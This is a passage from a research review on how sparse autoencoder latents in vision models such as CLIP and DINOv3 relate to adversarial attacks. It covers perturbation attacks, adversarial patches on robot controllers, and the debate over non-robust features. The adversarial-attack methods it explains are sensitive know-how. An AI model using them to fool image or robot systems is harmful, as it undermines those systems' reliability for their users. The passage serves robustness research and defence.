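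Other latents have nearly identical top images and quite different effects. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied latents of DINOv3 and of SigLIP 2, an image–text model similar to CLIP. They scaled one latent at a time in the patches $p$ where it was most active:

$$h'_p = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, w_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the latent's contribution, and setting $\gamma = 2$ doubles it. A separate decoder then turned the edited activations back into an image. Judging by the images that activated it most strongly, one latent could have represented pale tail feathers, a prominent tail, or a bird in flight, but increasing it only made the tail whiter.

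To measure how much such pictures help, Gu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two similar photographs would activate a latent more strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. For DINOv3 on bird photographs, the results were:

| Evidence about the latent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% |
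| All three | 74.8% |

A third of the answers were wrong with top images alone. The edited pictures helped, but less than images that do not activate the latent. Adding the edited pictures to both the top images and the non-activating images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder.

When Gu and colleagues steered a patch latent, its activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The rate was 87.0% for latents of the CLS token, which they steered through groups of patch latents. They attribute the failures to limits of both the SAE and the image decoder. An attack study would not need the image decoder, but it should pass the edited activation through the SAE again to confirm that the latent has returned to its clean value.

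A latent can also be active on a patch that didn't cause the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activations of latents in CLIP ViT-L/14 back to the patches that produced them in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. A latent they called "Despair" was highly active on a patch of background floor, but the activation came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. When the researchers added patches to a blank image one by one, the latents' activations recovered faster if they started with the patches with the largest traced contribution than if they started with the patches where the latent was most active.

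Han and colleagues checked 100 latents per layer by hand. At layer 22 of 24, about 14% were most active away from the part of the image that activated them, but such latents were rare before layer 9. In an attacked image, pixel changes in a corner may therefore activate a gibbon latent on the panda's ear. The study shows what activates a latent, but not how the latent affects the model's output.

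### Interventions on attacked images

No published study appears to have made these swaps on CLIP with a small perturbation. The experiments in which single components reproduced attacks on convolutional networks come closest to an insertion test. Joseph and colleagues came closest to a restoration when they suppressed text latents.

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to a latent during attacks on π0.5 and SmolVLA, two robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The attack was a visible patch that made the predicted movements wrong, so these were not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from clean runs, then chose the latent that changed most consistently when they switched the patch on and off. Whenever a separate detector flagged an attack, they subtracted some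 of that latent's contribution from every token.

π0.5 completed 54.4% of its tasks when there was no attack. When the patch appeared ten times per run, it completed 26.0% without the defence and 32.4% with it, so the defence recovered a little under a quarter of the loss. In the other three settings, the gains were between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points over 500 runs, small enough to be due to chance. Horiba and colleagues did not compare the latent with random latents.

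Suppressing the latent all the time reduced success without an attack from 54.4% to 35.2%, so the policy seems to need it even when there is no patch. In a smaller test, the defence worked best when it removed only 20 to 30% of the latent's contribution. This makes sense if the latent has a useful value on clean images, and it is a reason to restore clean values instead of setting latents to zero.

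Ding and colleagues intervened on whole layers. After measuring the drift of their concept scores under FGSM (the Jensen–Shannon distance), they retrained one layer at a time on a mixture of clean and attacked images for two epochs, with all other layers frozen. They report that layers with more drift consistently gained more robustness. The results for the CLIP-style ViT on CelebA portraits, which classified 70.1% of attacked images correctly before retraining, fit this only roughly:

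| Retrained layer | Drift before | Gain in accuracy under attack (points) | Drift after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 17.6 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 10.0 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 17.0 | 0.173 |
| 6 | 0.160 | 13.0 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 10.3 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.121 | 6.8 | 0.064 |
| 11 | 0.119 | 4.3 | 0.062 |

Layers that drift more tend to gain more, but not "consistently". Layer 4 drifts most, but layer 0 gains most, and layer 8 gains slightly more than layer 2 despite drifting less. The rank correlation between drift and gain, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely, is 0.93 in this table. It is 0.94 for ResNet-18 on CelebA, and on ImageNet it is 0.79 for the ViT and 0.83 for ResNet-18.

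A layer's drift can predict the gain from retraining it without causing the errors. Retraining an early layer can stop a perturbation before it spreads, so early layers of a ViT might gain more regardless of what happens to the concepts. In ResNet-18, later layers might gain more because they have many more weights to retrain. Drift also tends to be larger in the early layers of the ViT and the later layers of ResNet-18.

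The drift that remained after retraining is another reason to doubt that distorted concept scores cause the errors. In ResNet-18 on CelebA, retraining layer 17 raised accuracy under attack by 28.3 points, more than retraining any other single layer, but drift there fell only from 0.109 to 0.106. Only pooling and the final classifier follow that layer. If the distorted scores had caused the errors, correcting so many errors should have reduced the distortion more. Much of the drift may therefore be a by-product. However, Ding and colleagues don't say whether they also retrained the concept detectors. If they didn't, the detectors may be inaccurate on the retrained layer.

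Ding and colleagues also edited single concepts, but on ordinary mistakes rather than attacked images. When a model mistook a man's portrait for a woman's, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, and for the opposite mistake they lowered them to 0. These edits corrected predictions, more effectively in the deeper layers of the ViT. They conclude that uncertain concept scores had caused the mistakes. But with only two classes, pushing the scores towards the known right answer can correct a mistake whatever its cause. On an attacked portrait, it would be more informative to return the beard score only to its value on the clean portrait.

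### Dictionaries of models trained against attacks

Comparing ordinary and robust models is a less direct way to look for causes. If attacks work through certain features, training against attacks should weaken or rearrange those features. The main evidence from image models comes from Gorton and Lewis, who found that dictionaries reconstruct the activations of robust versions of ResNet-18 with less error, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

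Gorton and Lewis argue that a network with more superposition has more features active on each image, as well as more features for the SAE to learn. When directions are crowded, the SAE also has to represent one strong feature as several or leave out weak ones. They standardised each network's activations before training the dictionaries, so smaller activations alone can't explain why the robust networks did better.

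The rival explanation, that robust activations vary along fewer directions, could also account for a large difference. In a 512-dimensional layer where each feature's direction is at right angles to the others, 32 directions account for 6% of the variance if all directions vary equally. If the variance of direction $i$ is proportional to $1/i$, the first 32 account for 60%. Neither layer has any superposition, but a small number of latents describes the second much better. Standardising doesn't remove this difference, because it preserves the correlations between channels.

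A similar effect appears in a language model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small with and without gradient attacks on its word vectors. SAE reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the model trained with attacks. The variance of its activations was also more concentrated in a few directions, and this effect grew with the strength of the training attacks. The lower error may reflect this concentration, less superposition, or both.

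Elimadi then asked whether a model that is easier to reconstruct also has a simpler mechanism. The test was a task in which the model has to choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Elimadi counted how many internal connections were needed to reproduce a given share of the model's preference for the right name:

| Share reproduced | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
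| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model is simpler only if the explanation has to be nearly complete. Reconstruction error measures how compactly a dictionary can describe activations, but in this case it did not reliably indicate how many parts of the model produce a behaviour.

Robust training may also make reconstruction easier by removing features, as it did in Elimadi's toy models. That would reduce the number of features per dimension, but it wouldn't show that overlaps between features had caused the errors, because the attacks might have worked through the removed features.

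As Bereska and colleagues proposed, whether robust training removes features seems to depend on a model's spare capacity. When they narrowed ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, robust training on CIFAR-10 no longer added effective features to the late layers, but it still removed some from the early layers. They suggest training one dictionary on an ordinary and a robust model together to see which features robust training changes and which it replaces. With separate dictionaries, researchers don't know which latents in the two models correspond.

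For vision transformers, the closest study is still Gao and colleagues', which used blur and noise instead of optimised attacks. The SAE comparison showed hardly any change, but the tuned models reached the right class at an earlier layer. Training on either blur or noise brought little or no improvement on the other, so there is no reason to expect that either would help against PGD.

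## What the dictionaries say about non-robust features

Restoring latents one group at a time can show which of them cause an error, but not whether they detected a real feature of the class. A gibbon latent that changes CLIP's answer on an image of a panda may have detected a faint pattern that photographs of gibbons contain, or it may have activated only because its direction overlaps with those of other features. Only the first case would support the idea that attacks exploit non-robust features.

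### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

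It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

For example, suppose each image contains a coarse pattern and a fine one. The table gives their average strengths in class +1, and class −1 has the same averages with the opposite sign. The attacker may change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

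| Pattern | Average in class +1 | Spread within a class | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Fine | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.89 | −1.34 |

The fine pattern predicts the class better because it varies little within a class, but a change of 0.5 easily reverses it. The best linear classifier weights it 20 times as heavily as the coarse pattern. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the pattern that people can see.

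Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for two classes with Gaussian distributions, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between how the attacker measures distance and how the data vary. The attacker's measure weights all directions equally, while the data vary much less in some directions than in others. For a fixed total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

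### A training set built from a robust model

If non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 they had trained adversarially. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$ in the robust network's second-to-last layer. They gave the new image the label of $x$. Features of $x$ that the robust network did not use should therefore no longer predict the label.

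They built a control set in the same way from an ordinary network, and then trained new networks on both sets without any attacks. The perturbation sizes are Euclidean lengths:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Under attack, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
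| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The new network gained much of the adversarially trained network's robustness when trained on the robust set but none when trained on the control set, so how the sets were built can't alone explain the difference.

### Attacked images with the wrong labels

In their better-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to make an ordinary network classify each training image as a chosen wrong class $t$, and then relabelled the image as $t$. To a person, the resulting images look like nearly unchanged photographs with wrong labels. In one version, they chose $t$ at random for each image. In another, $t$ was always the next class in the list after the true one, so every image of one class got the same wrong label.

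They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on clean images with correct labels. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "primate".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

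Guessing would give about 10% on either dataset. With fixed targets, the visible content of each training image is paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from that content would mislabel the test images. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the label from the shifted rule for 16.2%. When the researchers computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, these figures were 5.8% and 65.5%.

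The two-pattern example shows how this can happen. An attack on an average image of class −1 moves the coarse pattern only from −1.0 to −0.98, but moves the fine one from −0.2 to +0.30. The image is then labelled +1. In the relabelled set, the fine pattern separates the labels more clearly than the coarse one, so a new linear classifier relies mainly on the fine pattern. It classifies about 94% of clean images correctly, even though it has learned to associate the coarse pattern with the wrong class.

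Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why attacks transfer. Networks that learn the same fragile patterns should share the same weaknesses. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from that set, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinary network of that architecture.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that every adversarial example reverses useful features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), they accept that overfitting and other model faults can also cause adversarial examples. But they claim that standard attacks do reverse useful features, so fixing those faults would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples.

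### Leakage, contamination and distillation

A new network might learn from faint traces of robust features instead. The reply by Engstrom and colleagues gives the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker can't change its sign. With random targets, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the new labels, but the attack shifts it towards the assigned label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. With fixed targets, the correlation starts at −1, and the attack only weakens it to −0.9.

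Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten linear features taken from a robust linear model. A classifier trained on only these features, using the CIFAR-10 set with random targets, reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images. This is a lower bound on the leakage, since more complex robust features could leak more. On the set with fixed targets, the same method gave 6.81%, below chance. The fixed-target result is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower accuracy.

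The definition has a weakness of its own. For a linear feature with weights $a$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the data, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, splits robust usefulness into two terms. With a limit on Euclidean length, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is how much of it an attacker can remove. Goh found two ways to make a useful but non-robust feature: adding up many fragile features that each weakly predict the label, or mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The robust part makes the mixture predictive and the fragile part makes it vulnerable to attack, so the mixture meets the definition even though no fragile pattern in the data predicts anything.

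Engstrom and colleagues point out that the fixed-target experiment can distinguish the two constructions. Suppose the fine pattern in the earlier example averages zero in both classes, but a badly trained model relies on it anyway. The attack still works by raising the fine pattern, and a new classifier still learns to rely on it. On clean images, however, the fine pattern is noise, and the coarse pattern pushes the new classifier toward the wrong class. It gets only about 42% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

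*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the perturbations aren't needed for this kind of learning. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, then kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, along with its wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% on the test set. In another experiment, a network for handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, and a second network trained on those labelled pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concludes that training on the wrong labels is a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs), because the labels contain information about the first model.

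Engstrom and colleagues reply that such distillation helps only if the first model's features generalise, which is what they had claimed. The data are compatible with both positions, but Wallace's result makes the relabelling experiment weaker evidence about the perturbation itself, because a network can learn from another's mistakes even on images with no added pattern.

### Attacks that don't teach

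Some adversarial examples carry no lesson about the target class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built them by attacking one ResNet-18, $f$, while keeping ten others, $f_i$, correct. For an image with true class $y$ and target $t$, the attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10. In the table, "transfer" is the share of attacks that also made a newly trained network choose the target. The last two columns describe networks trained on the relabelled images.

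| Attack | Success | Transfer | Correct labels on clean images | Shifted labels on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Whether an attack uses generalising features therefore depends on the method used to find it. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and add that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, because models trained on the attacks that failed to transfer also failed to generalise.

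However, Nakkiran's attacks may add non-robust features of the true class as well as avoid the target's features, because the second term of the loss rewards evidence for the true class in the other ten networks. A network trained on the relabelled images would then learn to associate these added features with the wrong class too. The very low accuracy on correct labels is therefore weaker evidence for attacks without features than it first appears.

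Most attacks on CLIP limit how much each pixel value can change. When ordinary PGD used this kind of limit, models trained on the relabelled set learned the shifted labels more strongly than the correct ones. Such attacks contain a useful signal, but it can be weaker than the visible content.

Nakkiran also gives an example with no fragile pattern in the data. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet-18 is trained until it fits the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel are enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. Here the vulnerability comes from overfitting, and stopping training after one epoch avoids it.

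### Fragile patterns without labels

The networks in these experiments learned from class labels, not from captions as CLIP did. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features stay useful under other kinds of training. Li, Wang and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using Ilyas and colleagues' matching method, then trained models on them in four ways. One method used labels. The other three were SimCLR, which gives two altered copies of an image similar vectors; a masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden patches; and a diffusion model, which removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the representations from these three methods.

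Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training reaches on ordinary images, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the score. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. With SimCLR alone, the ratios were 0.791 and 0.433. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained with SimCLR. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, much like an artificial trigger pattern, rather than real features of the images.

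The scores may understate how much information the fragile patterns carry. Each image in the non-robust set still looks like the random photograph it started from, whose visible content has nothing to do with the assigned label. Training without labels strongly favors representing that visible content over a faint pattern. The low score could mean that a network needs labels to find such patterns, even if they predict the class. The transfer results don't have this problem, and they also suggest that networks trained differently have different weaknesses.

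Li and colleagues also questioned the robust training set. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, reduced the accuracy of networks trained on such sets more than PGD did. In one comparison that limited the change to each pixel value, accuracy was 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. The networks were much less robust than the adversarially trained models used to make the sets, so training on this data alone did not make them reliably robust.

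CLIP was not among the models tested. Like SimCLR, it compares pairs, but one half of each pair is a caption. Using a faint pattern that predicts the word "gibbon" in captions lowers CLIP's loss, much as it would lower a classifier's. CLIP may therefore depend on the same fragile patterns as networks trained with labels, while DINO, which learned from images alone, may not. The Prisma dictionaries cover both CLIP and DINO, so researchers could attack the same photographs in each model and compare the latents that change.

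### How superposition could explain the relabelling result

Gorton and Lewis offer another explanation for why relabelled images teach the right classes. They propose that an attack encodes interfering combinations of useful circuits (groups of features and connections that do a particular job). They state this in one line of a table and don't test it.

An attack that changes a model's classification from "dog" to "cat" could work by activating the cat feature through interference from many unrelated features. A new network trained on similar photographs would develop features with similar overlaps, so the same perturbation would activate its cat feature too. Because the perturbed image is labeled "cat", the network would learn to connect that feature with the label. It would then classify clean photographs of cats correctly because real cats also activate the feature, even though the perturbation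 contained no pattern found in real cats.

This explanation requires different networks to share the same overlaps between features. In the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, networks shared overlaps only when correlations in the data forced them to arrange their features similarly. The explanation would also account for Nakkiran's results, since an attack that exploits overlaps specific to one network should neither transfer to other networks nor produce useful training data for them. The link between transfer and learning is therefore consistent with both views and isn't evidence for one over the other.

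Timing is a difficulty for the superposition account. The new network starts from random weights and is trained only on wrong labels. With fixed targets, it could learn to predict most of those labels from the visible content before it forms anything like a cat feature. The perturbations have to contain a signal strong enough to compete with that content from early in training, and a pattern that predicts the label directly would compete more easily than an accidental overlap between feature directions.

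Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if the network represents it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it interferes with them. Goh's two-term formula shows how changing the representation can have this effect even when the data and the feature stay the same. Suppose a feature has usefulness 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, and an attacker can shift the underlying features by a combined length of 0.35. If the feature overlaps with no others, its robust usefulness is 0.8 − 0.35/0.5, or 0.1. If it overlaps with 400 others by 0.05 each, as in the earlier calculation of interference, the same attack moves it 1.41 times as far. The interference also adds some noise on clean images, so usefulness falls slightly, to 0.76, but robust usefulness falls to about −0.18.

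Two theoretical papers divide along similar lines. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assumes that data contains sparse robust features and dense non-robust features. It proves that ordinary training then learns mainly the non-robust features, and that attacks push in the opposite direction to them. This supports Ilyas and colleagues, but it depends on the assumption that the data contains both kinds. *Feature Purification* (2020) uses "features" to mean a network's hidden weights. It proves that ordinary training produces weights that generalise but are not robust; adversarial training can make them robust. Fragility in this account is a property of what the network has learned, which is closer to the view of Stevinson and colleagues.

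### Measuring the usefulness of a latent

Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a network's second-to-last layer as its features. An SAE latent is likewise a function of the image, so one can compute its usefulness and robust usefulness for a target class. Take a sample in which half the images belong to the class, set $y = +1$ for these and $y = -1$ for the rest, and scale latent $z_j$ to mean 0 and variance 1 on the clean images. Calling the result $f_j$,

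$$U_j = \mathbb{E}\big[y f_j(x)\big], \qquad R_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f_j(x + \delta)\Big]$$

To estimate $R_j$, a researcher would run PGD on the latent itself, lowering it on images of the class and raising it on all others. A latent that is off gives no gradient through its ReLU, so the attack should target the value before the ReLU. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, which would make the estimate of $R_j$ too high.

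Suppose a gibbon latent activates with a fixed strength of 1 on 80% of gibbon photographs and 2% of others. Its usefulness is 0.79. If an attacker can lower the rate on gibbon photographs to 10% and raise the rate on others to 90%, its robust usefulness is −0.81. The latent then meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

That result fits two explanations of why the attack works. The latent may respond to a real but fragile pattern, such as a faint fur texture that gibbon photographs contain and that the attack adds to the panda. Or it may respond to the shape of a gibbon, which the attack doesn't add, and activate purely through interference because many other features overlap with its direction. In the second case, the latent is a mixture of the kind Goh described, with a robust, useful part and a fragile part that predicts nothing. Both cases give the same $U_j$ and $R_j$, so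 finding an active target-class latent doesn't distinguish them.

Nakkiran raises a more general version of this problem and calls the definition vacuous. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on altered ones, so measurements on natural images can't distinguish the two. The target-specific directions that Mikriukov and colleagues found in convolutional networks have the same ambiguity.

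### Why incidental latents don't refute non-robust features

A real but fragile pattern could look like interference if an attack on CLIP raised no gibbon latents and changed hundreds of incidental ones. For example, 500 latents might each have a usefulness of only 0.05 for the target class and vary independently within each class. Any one of them alone would classify about 52% of a balanced sample correctly, so it wouldn't be labeled a gibbon latent, but their sum would classify about 87% correctly. This sum of many weak, fragile features is Goh's other construction, and the one closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

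Giving a faint, non-robust pattern its own latent does little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, even if the classifier depends on the pattern. The SAE may instead split the pattern among latents for other things or leave it in the reconstruction error. An increase in the number of active latents (L0) doesn't rule out a non-robust pattern, since splitting one among several latents would also raise L0.

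The usual methods of choosing latents make this worse. Researchers prefer latents whose top images have something obvious in common, and Ilyas and colleagues warn against this kind of preference. If a model relies on patterns that people can't recognise, explanations restricted to recognisable ones will leave out part of what the model uses. Researchers should therefore test incidental latents as a group. One could train a linear classifier on clean images using only the latents that the attack changes, excluding the named target-class latents, and check whether it can recognise the target.

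Even a good result would leave some doubt, because several hundred latents may contain enough information about ordinary, visible content to recognise gibbons, whether or not the attack uses that information. A more specific test would be to fix each latent's weight at its average change under attack and check whether clean photographs of gibbons score higher than other photographs. This would be more informative at a middle layer than at a late one, where gibbons would probably score higher under any theory.

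Low-level latents are just as ambiguous. A latent for a surface texture fits the idea of a non-robust feature if the texture predicts the target class on clean images, but not if the texture is only a mark that PGD leaves. Measuring how well the first-layer latents that SAEgis found in Qwen2.5-VL predict the target class on clean images can distinguish these two cases.

### An experiment that would separate the views

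The relabelling experiment could be run on groups of latents. A researcher would attack CLIP with fixed targets, choose a middle layer, and divide the changed latents into target-class and incidental ones. For each group $S$, the researcher would then search for an image that has the attacked values on $S$ and the clean values everywhere else:

$$x_S = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{j \in S} \big(z_j(x') - z_j(x_{\text{adv}})\big)^2 + \sum_{j \notin S} \big(z_j(x') - z_j(x)\big)^2 + \|e(x') - e(x)\|_2^2$$

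Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image and $e$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. A third set of images would change only $e$ and keep all latents at their clean values. The search may not fully succeed, because pixels can't control every latent separately. The researcher would therefore have to report how closely each set matches its goal.

New networks would then train on the pixels of each set, with the target classes as labels, and classify clean photographs. They should not train on CLIP's activations, which would pass on CLIP's overlaps. If networks trained on the incidental set predicted the correct classes, those scattered latents would together carry a pattern that generalises. If they predicted the shifted labels, as networks trained on Nakkiran's attacks did, attacks through those latents would more likely work only on CLIP. The same comparison for the target-class set would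 show whether a raised gibbon latent reflects something other networks can learn. Ordinary PGD images could serve as the positive control and Nakkiran's attacks as the negative control.

Success could still come from overlaps that the new networks share with CLIP. The toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues could be used to test this, because its task contains no fragile patterns. One would attack a narrow network with several classes per dimension, relabel the attacked inputs with fixed targets, and train two new networks on them, one equally narrow and one with a dimension for every class. If both learned the shifted labels, superposition alone would not reproduce the result of Ilyas and colleagues, which would then be better evidence for fragile patterns in photographs. If only the narrow network learned the correct classes, shared overlaps would be enough to explain that result. If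 the wide network learned them too, networks could learn the task from the perturbations without shared overlaps or fragile patterns, and the relabelling experiment could no longer count as evidence for non-robust features.
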